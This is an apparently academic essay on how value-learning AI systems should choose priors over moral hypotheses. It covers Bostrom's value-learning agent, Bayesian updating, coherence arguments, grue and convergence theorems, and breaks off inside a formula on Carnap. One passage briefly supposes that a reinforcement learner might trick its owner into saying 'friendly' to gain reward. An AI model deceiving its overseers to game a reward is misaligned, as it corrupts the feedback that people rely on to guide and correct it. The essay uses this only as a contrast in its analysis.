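# Priors over Moral Hypotheses in Value-Learning Systems: Is Coherence Enough?

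## Value learning, moral hypotheses and the prior

In value learning, an AI system infers from evidence what it should pursue, instead of following a goal that its designers specified in full. The system starts with a range of moral hypotheses, which are claims about what is right or valuable that are precise enough to imply verdicts on particular cases. It assigns a probability to each hypothesis, and these starting probabilities are its prior. As it receives evidence, such as people's choices, their stated judgements or a supervisor's corrections, it revises the probabilities and acts on the resulting mixture of hypotheses.

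Someone has to choose the prior, and probability theory requires only that it be coherent. Its probabilities must obey the axioms of probability, and the system must update them on evidence by Bayes' rule. Many priors meet this standard, and they can lead to very different conduct. Anyone who builds a value-learning system decides, if only by default, whether to require more than coherence and what else to require. That decision is partly a problem in the philosophy of probability and partly one in ethics.

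### Why learn values at all

On the usual model of rational choice, a designer who wants a machine to promote happiness must supply a utility function, which assigns every possible state of the world a number for how good it is. Bostrom (2014) describes a programmer in this position in *Superintelligence*, and notes that justice, freedom or human rights would raise similar issues. The programmer must define happiness in operations that a computer can carry out, but philosophers disagree about how to paraphrase it even into other equally abstract terms, as Petersen (2020) repeats from Bostrom in *Machines learning values*. Soares writes in *The Value Learning Problem* that the machine would act as programmed, however poorly the formal specification fitted its designers' intentions.

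When a task is too complex to spell out, programmers often build a machine that learns it, as they did for the board game Go. Petersen uses the program AlphaZero to explain why final values are hard to learn this way. After some hours of playing chess against itself, AlphaZero came to value its queen above its knights. But this learned value was only instrumental to winning, the final value its designers had fixed, and AlphaZero would sacrifice the queen whenever doing so won the game. Learning requires a standard against which to measure error. If a machine corrects its supposedly final goal against a standard, then that standard was already its final goal.

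### Bostrom's value-learning agent

Bostrom's way out is to fix the final goal but describe it indirectly, so that the machine has to find out what it contains. He adapted the design from Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, and called the result AI-VL. Instead of a single utility function the agent considers many, and it estimates the value of a possible world w, in Petersen's statement of the formula, as

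Û(w) = Σ Uᵢ(w) × P(ν(Uᵢ) | w)

Each Uᵢ is a candidate utility function, and Uᵢ(w) is the score it gives to w. The term ν(Uᵢ) is the claim that Uᵢ meets the "value criterion", the condition that makes a utility function the correct one, and P(ν(Uᵢ) | w) is the probability of that claim if w is the actual world. The agent multiplies each score by the matching probability and adds the results. In Petersen's example, the agent is 3% confident in one utility function, 17% in another, and so on.

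In one possible world, a hospital keeps its patients cheerful by withholding bad news. One candidate function counts only how people feel and scores this world at 10. Another also counts honesty and scores it at −5. If the agent assigns these functions probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, it values the world at 7 − 1.5 = 5.5 and prefers it to a world that both functions score at zero. If the probabilities are swapped, the value falls to 3 − 3.5 = −0.5 and the preference reverses. When the agent has no evidence yet, this reversal is due entirely to the prior.

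The value criterion replaces the written-out goal of older designs. Bostrom illustrates this with an agent that must maximize the values described in a sealed envelope. The agent cares about those values from the start but does not know what they are, so it learns about them by studying the person who wrote them down. Its goal stays the same, and only its beliefs about the goal change. Petersen is willing to call this learning a final value because people do something similar. Someone who wants happiness, for example, may take half a lifetime to find out what it consists in.

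The criterion distinguishes a value learner from a reinforcement learner, which learns to maximize a reward signal. *Superintelligence 21*, a reading-group post on Bostrom's book, supposes that an owner keeps telling a machine which of its actions are "friendly". A reinforcement learner would perhaps care about hearing the word, and would gain by tricking the owner into saying it. A value learner would treat the word as evidence about something else it cares about, so trickery would only make that evidence less reliable. This holds only if the criterion refers to something beyond the word, which the designers must ensure.

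Petersen therefore complains that AI-VL "pushes much of the problem back a step". (Bostrom himself calls it "wildly computationally intractable".) The designers no longer need to define happiness, but they do need a detailed criterion that is largely under their control and that a computer can use to infer what satisfies it. Petersen's more practical example, "Do what humans would find most rewarding", leaves open which humans, at what point in their lives, and what to do when their behaviour and their reports conflict. Even a perfect criterion would define only what makes a utility function correct. The formula also needs a prior, which is the probability, before any evidence, that a given function meets the criterion, and the criterion does not supply it.

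Petersen's own proposal faces a form of the same difficulty. He would give a machine many simple goals and let them blend into one complex goal, which he illustrates with the decision theorist Howard Raiffa's choice between Columbia and Harvard. Petersen invents scores for research, comfort and culture, giving Harvard 7, 8 and 4 and Columbia 5, 6 and 9. Weights of 5, 3 and 2 favour Harvard by 67 to 61, while weights of 3, 3 and 4 favour Columbia by 69 to 61. To settle such weights, Petersen looks to the "overall coherence" of an agent's goals and beliefs, by which he means how well they support one another. This may be a sensible requirement, but as he points out, it goes beyond the coherence of probability theory.

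### How evidence changes the probabilities

Bayes' rule gives the probability of a hypothesis H once evidence E has come in:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

P(H) is the prior. P(E | H) is the likelihood, the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. The result, P(H | E), is the posterior. P(E) is the total probability of the evidence across all the hypotheses, and dividing by it makes the posteriors add up to one.

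Suppose a system is learning when lying is wrong and considers three rules. Under the strict rule, lying is always wrong. Under the harm rule, it is wrong unless it prevents serious harm. Under the discovery rule, it is wrong only if the lie is discovered. The system then hears a person it has reason to trust approve of a lie that saved a fugitive's life and was never discovered. People sometimes misjudge, so the designers set the likelihood of this approval at 0.1 if the strict rule is true and at 0.9 if either of the others is.

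| Rule | Prior | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 0.50 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Harm | 0.30 | 0.9 | 0.27 | 0.54 |
| Discovery | 0.20 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.36 |

The products add up to 0.50, and dividing each by that total gives the last column. The judgement has confirmed the discovery rule in the technical sense of raising its probability, from 0.20 to 0.36, but the rule is still more likely false than true.

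Suppose the harm rule is correct. The discovery rule is then a spurious moral hypothesis: it fits the evidence so far but gives wrong verdicts on other cases, because it permits every fraud that nobody uncovers. More evidence of the same kind will not expose it. Each further undiscovered, life-saving lie that people approve of pushes the strict rule's probability closer to zero, but the other two rules stay in a ratio of three to two, so the harm rule approaches 0.60 and the discovery rule 0.40. If the designer had started with 0.20 on the harm rule and 0.30 on the discovery rule, the same judgements and the same formula, correctly applied, would have left the system about 60% confident in the wrong rule. Only a case on which the two rules disagree can change their ratio, and the system may have to act before it receives one.

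Real systems consider far more hypotheses, and calculating the posterior exactly soon becomes impractical. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023) uses the term "Bayesian oracle" for an idealized reasoner that can always find the exact posterior. Approximation adds errors of its own, but even the oracle would have stayed at 0.60 and 0.40.

### Two readings of "moral hypothesis"

The harm rule can be read as a claim about what people value, namely that the members of some community, or a particular user, object to lies except those that prevent serious harm. It can also be read as a claim about what is right, regardless of who accepts it. Writers on value learning switch between these readings, sometimes without saying so. Petersen mostly discusses how a machine could come to share human values, and treats which values it should learn as a separate, ethical question. Armstrong (2015),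 in *Motivated Value Selection*, describes Dewey's idea as having an agent learn "moral facts".

The choice of reading changes what the numbers in the table mean. On the first reading, the likelihood of 0.9 measures how reliably a member of the community expresses the community's values, so asking enough members settles the matter. On the second, it measures how reliably people detect what is right, so even a unanimous community may be mistaken, as communities that approved of slavery were. The choice also changes when a philosophical argument is relevant. A proof that two popular principles contradict each other bears on what is right whether or not anyone is persuaded by it, but it bears on what people value only to the extent that it reveals their commitments or predicts that they will change their minds.

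The choice of criterion also affects the term P(ν(Uᵢ) | w). If the criterion is the text in the envelope, a complete description of the world includes that text, so the term is one for the function described there and zero for the rest. All the uncertainty is then about which world is actual, and ordinary observation can reduce it. If the criterion is what is in fact right, the system's conclusions depend much more on the prior, because two systems could agree on every observable detail of w and still assign different probabilities to the same utility function. Some philosophers hold that moral facts are natural facts of some kind, in which case w would settle them, but the system would still need to know which natural facts those are.

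Another confusion comes from using one number for two quantities. *Accounting for Context* (Szabo and Modgil, 2026) uses credences, or degrees of belief, in competing ethical theories. It treats a credence mainly as a proxy for the share of people who endorse a theory, but notes that a credence can also express one person's confidence. If half of a population favours utilitarianism, a larger survey will make us more certain that the share is 0.5, whereas the probability that utilitarianism is true should move towards zero or one as good evidence accumulates, if such evidence exists. Bayes' rule applies to that probability and to beliefs about the size of the share, but not to the share itself.

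In *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, Knoks and Slavkovik (2026) complain that engineers usually let people train a system or comment on its behaviour without asking whether what those people provide is suitable. The complaint has some force even on the first reading, because people can misreport what they value. It is much more serious on the second, because the whole argument from human feedback to moral truth depends on the assumption that the feedback is suitable.

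### Where the credences came from in one working system

In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2021) built agents that act on several ethical theories at once. They trained the agents in small grid worlds modelled on the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will hit a number of people unless the agent diverts it towards someone else. Their utilitarian theory counts every harm, while their deontological theory, which judges acts by rules, counts only the harms that the agent itself causes. Each theory i has a credence Cᵢ and a function Wᵢ that scores the agent's actions and their immediate outcomes. The simplest method rewards the agent with the sum of Cᵢ × Wᵢ, much as in Bostrom's formula.

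That sum makes sense only if the theories share a scale. If one theory is scored in units a million times smaller, its numbers will outweigh the other's at almost any credence. Real differences in stakes can have a similar effect, which *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (2023) examines. A theory with a credence of 1% and a thousand units at stake contributes 10 to the sum, slightly more than the 9.9 from a theory with a credence of 99% and ten units at stake. A designer therefore cannot assume that a theory with a small prior will have little effect on the system's decisions.

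Ecoffet and Lehman used voting schemes to limit such effects. In one, which they call Nash voting, every theory has the same budget of votes, and the votes it casts are weighted by its credence. In the basic trolley problem, the theory with the higher credence determined the agent's action, regardless of how many people were on the track. With two theories, a shift in credence from 0.49 to 0.51 would be enough to reverse that action. A second scheme adjusts each theory's scores for how widely they vary, and under this scheme the outcome depended on both the credences and the number of people.

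Ecoffet and Lehman assumed that the credences were "set and fixed", for example by the designer's beliefs or by a survey of the people affected. A credence based on the designer's beliefs fits the idea of a probability that a theory is true, while one based on a survey fits the idea of a share of opinion. Elsewhere they remark that credences suggest that only one of the theories may turn out to be the true reward, which favors the probability interpretation. They also showed how to train an agent across a wide range of credences, so that a designer can change them later without retraining it. They left agents that revise their own credences from experience as an ambitious direction for later work.

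Some later work avoids that problem. Szabo and Modgil's system does change its credences as it acts, but in response to circumstances. In their example, a small firefighting robot can save either a store of scarce insulin or an unconscious patient. It starts with credences of 0.6 in utilitarianism and 0.4 in deontology. The utilitarian case for the insulin depends on a forecast about a military blockade, which the robot lacks the computing power to make well, so for that option they multiply the utilitarian credence by 0.1. Rescaled to add up to one, the credences become about 0.13 and 0.87. The arithmetic looks like Bayes' rule and still takes the original 0.6 and 0.4 as inputs, but the factor of 0.1 represents how reliably the robot can apply the theory, not how probable some evidence would be if the theory were true.

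*Acting for the Right Reasons* (2024) does not use credences. Its agent ranks a set of moral rules by priority, and an authority called a moral judge corrects it. When the agent waits at a bridge instead of rescuing someone from the water, the judge replies that it should have made the rescue because the person was drowning, and the agent ranks that duty above the one it had followed. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) develops the same mechanism, and says it guarantees that the agent will follow the correction in every later situation with the same morally relevant facts. No one has to choose a prior, but a single mistaken correction takes full effect, where a Bayesian system would have given it limited weight. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) keeps to Bayesian methods, and proposes to infer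 a person's values from both their behaviour and their other values. This is learning in the full sense, but it is learning about what someone values rather than what is right.

A Bayesian system needs a prior on either reading, and the reading-group post on Bostrom's book suggests research on what kind of prior, over what kind of value functions, a value learner should have. General accounts of rational belief offer some help beyond coherence. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* adds "some further constraints" to the probability axioms and to updating on evidence, and names one, the Probability Coordination Principle, which ties degrees of belief to known objective chances. This principle helps with dice and radioactive atoms, but nobody knows of an objective chance that the harm rule is true. A designer can start the harm rule at 0.30 and the discovery rule at 0.20, or the other way round,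 without breaking any axiom, which leaves open the question of which coherent priors are acceptable.

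## What coherence settles and what it leaves open

### The axioms and the updating rule

Coherence consists of three axioms and a rule for updating probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives the axioms: no probability is negative; a tautology (a statement true by logic alone, such as "lying is wrong or it is not") has probability 1; and the probability of "A or B" is the sum of the two probabilities whenever A and B cannot both be true. The rule is conditionalization. Someone who learns only E should set the new probability of any claim A to the old conditional probability P(A | E), which is P(A and E) divided by P(E). Bayes' rule is the same ratio with its numerator written as likelihood times prior.

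The exact wording of the second axiom matters more in ethics than elsewhere. Some philosophers strengthen it to give every necessary truth probability 1, and many philosophers hold that basic moral principles, if true, are necessarily true. If both are right, a coherent system would already be certain of the correct morality. Nobody could check a prior against that standard without already knowing which morality is correct, so a designer has to use the weaker axiom.

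The third axiom covers any finite number of rival claims. A stronger principle, countable additivity, extends it to an endless list of them. Under this principle, no prior can give every hypothesis on such a list the same probability, because equal positive probabilities would add up to infinity and probabilities of zero would add up to zero, rather than one. A designer who accepts countable additivity and an endless list of moral rules must therefore favour some rules over others before seeing any evidence. Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage, two founders of the subjective theory of probability, both denied that rational belief has to obey countable additivity.

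### The argument from sure loss

The best-known argument for the axioms is a betting argument that goes back to the philosopher Frank Ramsey in 1926. In it, a person's probability for a claim is the price in dollars at which they would buy or sell a bet that pays $1 if the claim is true. Suppose a system assigns 0.6 to "lying to patients is wrong" and also 0.6 to "lying to patients is not wrong". It should be willing to pay 60 cents for a bet on each. Exactly one bet pays out, so the system spends $1.20 to receive $1 and loses 20 cents whichever claim is true. If both probabilities were 0.4, a bookmaker could buy both bets from the system for 80 cents and collect $1.

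A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees a loss. The Dutch book theorem states that a bookmaker can construct one against anybody whose betting prices violate the probability axioms. Lehman and Kemeny independently proved the converse in 1955, showing that a bookmaker limited to finitely many bets cannot construct one against anybody whose prices obey the axioms.

Nobody will settle a bet on whether lying to patients is wrong, so the system is in no danger of losing money this way. The same difficulty arises outside ethics. An incoherent person can refuse to bet or may never meet a clever bookmaker, and Alan Hájek has stressed that a generous bookmaker could reverse every bet and give that person a sure gain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore favours a different reading, close to what Ramsey seems to have meant, on which the bets expose a fault in how the person evaluates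 options. The system has this fault even if no money changes hands, because its own numbers make each of the two bets fair when the pair cannot be.

Even this reading assumes that anyone who finds two bets fair separately should find them fair together. A man with four dollars who needs two for the bus might accept either of two $2 bets alone but sensibly refuse to take both. The assumption is safer for a machine like Bostrom's value-learning agent, because it already values its options by adding up weighted scores.

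David Lewis devised a similar argument for conditionalization. Suppose a person would now sell a bet on some claim for 50 cents, with the sale cancelled if E turns out false, but plans to price the same bet at 60 cents after learning E. A bookmaker can buy the bet at 50 cents and sell it back at 60 once E is known. In the version in Talbott's *Supplement to Bayesian Epistemology* (2008), the person also pays two cents for a side bet that returns ten cents if E is true. If E is true, the trade loses ten cents and the side bet gains eight. If E is false, the trade is cancelled and the side bet loses two cents, so the person loses two cents either way.

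Bas van Fraassen pointed out that the bookmaker can force a sure loss only on somebody with a fixed plan for responding to E. People often have no such plan, but a value-learning system does because its updating rule is part of its program. The argument therefore fits such systems better than it fits people. Dmitri Gallow added that the possible pieces of evidence must not overlap, because otherwise even a person who conditionalizes faithfully can face a sure loss. A supervisor's feedback meets that condition if the only allowed answers are "wrong" and "permissible", but it may not if the supervisor talks to the system freely.

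### The argument from accuracy

Philosophers who dislike basing a rule of belief on gambling can measure losses by distance from the truth instead of in money. The ideal probability is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. The Brier score, a common measure of inaccuracy, is the sum of the squared distances between each probability and its ideal. For the system with 0.6 on both claims, the penalty is 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52, whichever claim is true. With 0.5 on both, it would be 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 either way. Assigning 0.6 to both is therefore less accurate whatever the moral facts are, and the system can calculate this without any information about those facts.

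The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) gives the general theorem that every incoherent set of probabilities has a coherent rival that scores better on accuracy in every possible case, and that no coherent set has such a rival. The theorem applies to any measure of accuracy that is continuous and "strictly proper", which means that each coherent set has a better expected score than any alternative when the expectation is calculated with that set's own probabilities.

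The second half of that theorem limits how much the argument can help a designer. A system that assigns probability 0.98 to "cruelty is permissible" and 0.02 to its denial would pay 98 cents and 2 cents for two bets that together return exactly $1, so there is no Dutch book. Its Brier penalty, out of a possible 2, is 0.0008 if cruelty is permissible and 1.9208 if it is not. Swapping the two probabilities swaps the penalties, so the resulting system does far better if cruelty is wrong and far worse if it isn't. The accuracy argument rules out a set of probabilities only when some rival does better in both cases. The 0.98 prior passes both tests, as would a prior of 0.999999.

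If we exclude the case in which cruelty is permissible, on the grounds that it could not have been, no system can receive the penalty of 0.0008. A probability of 0 then scores better than every other number, so the argument counts against a person with a 2% doubt as well as the system at 0.98. This is the same requirement as the strengthened axiom. Everyone who is less than certain of the moral truth fails it, and it doesn't help a designer who doesn't already know that truth.

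Hilary Greaves, Michael Caie and others have raised a different objection, that comparing scores case by case makes sense only if holding a belief does not affect whether it is true. The objection applies to ethics mainly when the hypotheses concern what people value, since a system that acts on its view of people's values may change those values.

A system's initial probability of 0.98 that cruelty is permissible can fall with evidence. If the system receives people's judgements that cruelty is wrong, and assigns each judgement an independent 10% chance of error, each one divides the odds that cruelty is permissible by nine. The odds start at 49 to 1, so the probability falls to 0.84 after one judgement, 0.38 after two and 0.06 after three. It falls because the system assigns condemnation a higher probability if cruelty is wrong than if it is permissible. Coherence does not require this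 difference. The system could just as coherently assign condemnation a 90% probability in both cases, and then no number of condemnations would change the probability from 0.98.

### Three rules about lying to patients

An invented example, with round numbers, isolates the difficulty. A hospital's value-learning system considers only three moral hypotheses:

- K: lying to a patient is wrong.
- S: lying to a patient is wrong unless the patient has no relatives.
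- N: lying to a patient is permissible.

The designers give K, S and N a prior probability of 1/3 each. Supervisors then judge twenty particular lies to be wrong, all of which happen to concern patients with relatives. Each verdict has an independent 10% chance of error. If K or S is true, every verdict is correct, and the probability of the series is 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12. If N is true, all twenty verdicts are mistakes, which has a probability of 1 in 10²⁰.

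| | Even prior | After 1 verdict | After 2 verdicts | After 20 verdicts | Skewed prior | After 20 verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | 0.333 | 0.474 | 0.497 | 0.500 | 0.66 | 0.985 |
| S | 0.333 | 0.474 | 0.497 | 0.500 | 0.01 | 0.015 |
| N | 0.333 | 0.053 | 0.006 | almost 0 | 0.33 | almost 0 |

Starting from the even prior, the system has done nearly all its learning after two verdicts. The other eighteen finish off N and achieve nothing else. S has gone from a third to a half, so the evidence has confirmed it, although nothing in the twenty cases favours it over K. With the skewed prior, S ends at about 0.015. Dividing Bayes' rule for S by Bayes' rule for K shows why:

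P(S | E) / P(K | E) = [P(E | S) / P(E | K)] × [P(S) / P(K)]

The first fraction on the right compares how well the two hypotheses predicted the evidence. Here it equals 1, so the designers' ratio of S to K does not change, just as the ratio of the harm rule to the discovery rule did not.

Like the discovery rule, S can be confirmed and still be improbable. In both runs the verdicts multiply its probability by about 1.5. K and S share the probability that N loses, so this multiplier depends on how probable N was at the start, not on anything specific to S. Had N started at 0.9, with K and S at 0.05 each, the same twenty verdicts would have made S ten times as probable, but still only as probable as K. An engineer who looks only at which moral rules have gained most during training could easily misjudge the probabilities the system assigns to them.

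If a patient without relatives now asks about a diagnosis, the probability that lying to this patient is wrong equals the probability of K, since S and N both permit the lie. That probability is 0.5 on the even prior and 0.985 on the skewed one. If the designers had assigned prior probabilities of 0.66 to S and 0.01 to K, it would be 0.015, and the system would be almost sure that it may lie. All three systems are coherent and have learned correctly from the same evidence. A single verdict on a patient without relatives would shift the odds between K and S by a factor of nine, so it matters a great deal which questions the supervisors answer.

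Most people would call S silly and give it a very low prior. They would be right, because having relatives has no bearing on whether a patient may be deceived, but that is a moral reason and the axioms contain no moral claims. The axioms also give no basis for treating S differently from a rule of the same logical form that many people accept, such as "lying to a patient is wrong unless the patient has asked not to hear the truth".

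### Goodman's grue

Nelson Goodman made the general form of this problem famous in 1955 with the invented colour word "grue". *Gruesome predictions* (Neth, 2026) uses a two-stone version, in which an emerald is "grue" if it is green and we observe it first, or blue and we observe it second. "Bleen" is defined the same way with the colours swapped. If the first emerald is green, it fits both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", but the second emerald would be green under the first hypothesis and blue under the other. S is to K roughly as grue is to green, because the two rules match on every case examined so far and differ on the rest.

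Neth compares three priors over the possible colours of the two emeralds, where GB means that the first is green and the second blue.

| What the prior treats as equally likely | GG | GB | BG | BB | Second green, given first green |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every sequence | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Every number of green emeralds | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Every number of grue emeralds | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/3 |

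Before any observation, all three priors give the second emerald an even chance of being green, but after a green first emerald their probabilities differ. If every sequence is equally likely, the colours of observed emeralds don't change the probabilities for later ones. Even after ninety-nine green emeralds, the hundredth would still have an even chance of being blue. A green emerald makes the next one more likely to be green under the middle prior, and less likely under the prior based on grue. All three priors are coherent, and each arguably expresses ignorance by treating the possibilities equally. A Bayesian's way of responding to evidence is, as Neth puts it, "already written into her prior".

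The table also applies to the hospital example if G stands for "lying is wrong in this case" and B for "lying is permissible", where the first case involves relatives and the second does not. If a system with the last prior learned that lying to the first patient is wrong, it would become more willing to lie to the second.

Anyone who objects that grue is an artificial word, and S an artificial rule with an exception tacked on, is appealing to simplicity and must first say which words count as basic. Somebody who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" could define green as "grue and observed first, or bleen and observed second", and find our word the contrived one. Moral words can be redefined in the same way. Suppose we call an act "wrongish" if it is wrong and the patient has relatives, or if it is permissible and the patient has none. S is then the plain rule that lying to patients is always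 wrongish, while K needs an exception.

Neth's best argument for favouring green over grue is a symmetry requirement called exchangeability. A prior is exchangeable if any two sequences with the same number of green emeralds are equally probable, whatever their order. This rules out the grue prior for three or more emeralds, since with three it gives 1/4 to GBB but only 1/12 to BBG. However, a speaker of a language that uses grue can require exchangeability for grue instead. Neth also gives a reason that does not depend on language. If we pick emeralds at random, and their colours have nothing to do with when we look at them, then order should not matter.

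That seems a good answer for emeralds, but it does not help with K and S. The supervisors' twenty cases were not a random sample of patients, since every patient in them had relatives. And assuming that a lie's wrongness has nothing to do with whether the patient has relatives just amounts to preferring K to S. Exchangeability can also make a learner miss patterns. Neth notes that after a long run of green, blue, green, blue, the middle prior still gives the next emerald only about an even chance of being green. Similarly, if patients who had agreed to be kept in the dark alternated with patients who had not, a learner whose prior treated all patients as interchangeable would never learn that agreement made the difference.

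### Whether priors wash out

Bayesians usually answer worries about arbitrary starting points by saying that enough shared evidence makes them irrelevant. This reply is most convincing for the system that started at 0.98 on cruelty and fell to 0.06 after three judgements. Convergence theorems support the reply mathematically, but they help here only if their conditions are met.

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved the best known of them in 1962. Two observers with priors P and Q watch the same endless sequence of observations. Suppose that any event with probability zero under P also has probability zero under Q, which makes Q absolutely continuous with respect to P. Let dₙ be the largest gap, across all possible future events, between the probabilities the two observers assign after n observations. The theorem states that dₙ shrinks to zero with probability 1 according to Q. If the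 condition also holds in the other direction, dₙ shrinks to zero with probability 1 according to P as well. Miller and Sanchirico (1996), in *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"*, explain the condition as requiring the observers to agree on what events are possible.

The theorem puts no bound on how long merging takes. In a simulation from *Merging of Opinions*, QuantEcon's lecture on the theorem, two observers watch a coin that lands heads 65% of the time. One initially assigns heads a probability of 0.11 and the other 0.89. After 600 tosses, their forecasts for the next toss differ by about one percentage point, but the largest difference between their probabilities for any future event has fallen only from 0.99 to 0.23.

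The hospital example meets the theorem's condition. The even prior and the skewed prior both give all three hypotheses some probability, so their designers agree about which sequences of verdicts could occur. Their predictions then converge in the theorem's sense. After twenty verdicts, both designers give a probability of 0.9 that the next will be "wrong", and they will keep agreeing about patients with relatives as more verdicts come in. But one still gives S a probability of 0.5 and the other 0.015. The theorem covers only future verdicts in the observed sequence, and that sequence includes no patients without relatives.

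Gaifman and Snir (1982), in *Probabilities Over Rich Languages, Testing and Randomness*, proved a result that comes closer to what a designer needs, because it covers hypotheses as well as observations. They consider a prior over the sentences of a formal language, updated by learning one by one whether each sentence on a certain list is true. As long as any two possible worlds differ on at least one listed sentence, the probability of every sentence in the language tends to 1 if the sentence is true and to 0 if it is false, except in a set of worlds to which the prior gives probability zero. Two people who give probability zero to the same sets of worlds therefore end up agreeing about hypotheses too.

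The separation condition fails here. A world where K is true and a world where S is true can match in every verdict about patients with relatives, so no list of such verdicts can distinguish them.

Verdicts on other patients would help only to the extent that they are accurate. If everyone in the hospital had picked up the same mistaken exception for patients without relatives, they would give the same verdicts as people who judge correctly in a world where S is true. This may not matter if the hypotheses are about what the supervisors value, since a shared and settled exception is presumably part of what they value. But if the hypotheses are about what is right, the two worlds are different, and only the designers' assumption that errors are independent and occur 10% of the time excludes the shared mistake. The designers made that assumption before the first verdict, and it cannot be tested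 with unanimous verdicts.

The probability in "with probability 1" is the observer's own. A designer who leaves S off the list has given it probability zero. If S is nevertheless true, the system will keep dividing its confidence between K and N, however many verdicts it receives about patients without relatives. If a second system is certain of S and patients of both kinds keep arriving, any finite run of verdicts is possible under both systems' priors, yet QuantEcon proves that in such cases the gap dₙ stays at 1 forever. The first system's prior would still give probability 1 to its converging to the truth.

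Priors wash out between hypotheses that make different predictions about the evidence a system actually receives. K and S make the same predictions about that evidence, so a designer who wants S to end at a probability of 0.015 instead of 0.985 has to set the prior accordingly. Subjective and objective Bayesians disagree about whether rationality itself requires that choice of prior.

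## The dispute between subjective and objective Bayesians

A subjective Bayesian holds that a rational prior has to meet few or no requirements beyond coherence. On this view, the hospital's designers may give K, the rule that lying to patients is always wrong, a much higher prior than S, which makes an exception for patients without relatives, or they may do the opposite. An objective Bayesian holds that there are further requirements, which may leave only one rational prior for a person with given information. Both schools developed their views by considering coins, insurance and scientific laws, and some of their arguments change when the hypotheses are moral.

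### Coherence and nothing more

Frank Ramsey wrote *Truth and Probability* in 1926 partly to answer the economist John Maynard Keynes, whose *A Treatise on Probability* (1921) had argued that probability is a logical relation between propositions. On Keynes's view, this relation fixes how strongly anyone with a given body of evidence should believe a conclusion. Ramsey replied that he could not perceive these relations, and he suspected that nobody else could either, because people agreed so little about which relation held between any two propositions. He proposed to measure how strongly a person believes something by how they would act on it, and to require only that these degrees of belief be consistent with one another.

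His complaint is at least as strong in ethics. People who agree on all the facts about a lie still disagree about how heavily those facts count against it, and nobody can point to a logical relation that settles the disagreement.

Ramsey thought that reasoning well took more than consistency, and also wanted to judge habits of thought by how well they worked. If someone habitually infers that a toadstool is unwholesome because it is yellow, the best degree of belief in that conclusion is the proportion of yellow toadstools that are unwholesome. A mycologist can find this proportion by testing toadstools. A designer who wanted to grade a habit of moral judgement in the same way would have to count how often its verdicts were right, which requires already knowing which verdicts are right.

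Bruno de Finetti went further and denied that there are any objective probabilities to discover. He still had to explain why people who see a coin land heads 70 times in 100 come to expect heads. He did so with a theorem about exchangeable sequences, in which order makes no difference. If a person's probabilities for an endless sequence of tosses are exchangeable, the probability of any particular series of n tosses with k heads has the form

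P = ∫₀¹ pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ dμ(p)

where μ spreads a total weight of one over the numbers between 0 and 1. The same formula describes somebody who thinks the coin has a fixed but unknown chance p of landing heads and who weights the possible values of p by μ. So the person learns from frequencies as if the coin had such a chance, whether or not it does. On de Finetti's view, though, nothing obliges anybody to treat the tosses as exchangeable in the first place.

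Leonard Savage derived probabilities from preferences in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). He listed conditions that a reasonable person's choices should meet. For example, someone who prefers a to b and b to c should also prefer a to c. He proved that anyone who meets all the conditions acts as if maximizing expected utility with one definite set of probabilities. The conditions don't determine which set, and Savage accepted that two reasonable people with the same evidence may differ in their confidence. The conditions also don't restrict what a person wants, so someone who wants others to suffer can meet them all.

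Objective Bayesians think subjectivism is too tolerant. If all coherent priors are equally good, one scientist can accept a theory and another reject it on the same data without either making a mistake. Subjectivists usually answer that further evidence will lead the two to agree, but it need not do so for K and S. A subjectivist about moral priors therefore has to accept that two systems may disagree permanently without either being at fault.

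Subjectivists have another answer, which I find — 

and objective Bayesians should find too — hard to dismiss. A rule for choosing priors only moves the choice elsewhere, because somebody has to select the rule and the list of hypotheses it applies to.

### Known chances

David Lewis counted himself a subjectivist and still thought coherence too weak. Suppose a person knows only that a coin has a 0.7 chance of landing heads, but is 0.2 confident that it will. No axiom forbids this. In *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance* (1980), Lewis excluded it with what he called the Principal Principle:

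C(A | the chance of A is x, and E) = x

C is a reasonable prior, A is any claim, and E is any "admissible" evidence, meaning evidence that bears on A only through A's chance. For a coin toss, the results of earlier tosses are admissible, but a reliable report of the outcome is not, and someone who has such a report should go by it.

The principle ties other beliefs to beliefs about chances, but does not restrict the beliefs about chances themselves. Two people can therefore satisfy it and still assign different probabilities to heads. Someone who divides their confidence equally between a chance of 0.2 and a chance of 0.6 must give heads a probability of 0.4, while someone who is 90% confident in the higher chance must give it 0.56.

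Designers can use this principle when the hypotheses concern what people value. If 70% of a hospital's patients want to hear bad news, and the system meets a patient at random, its prior that this patient wants to hear bad news should be 0.7. The principle also applies to some likelihoods. If 90 of 100 supervisors condemn a certain lie, and the system consults one of the 100 at random, it should assign probability 0.9 to that supervisor condemning the lie.

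Neither number is a probability that the lie is wrong. No random process drew K or S from a pool of moral rules. If basic moral truths are necessary, one could give the true ones a chance of 1. But as with the strengthened axiom, a designer could use this only if they already knew which ones were true.

### Stronger constraints

Rudolf Carnap tried to turn Keynes's logical relations into something people could calculate. In *The Continuum of Inductive Methods* (1952), he considered objects that each belong to one of k kinds. If nᵢ of the first n objects were of kind i, the probability that the next one will be is

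(nᵢ + λ/k) / (n + λ)

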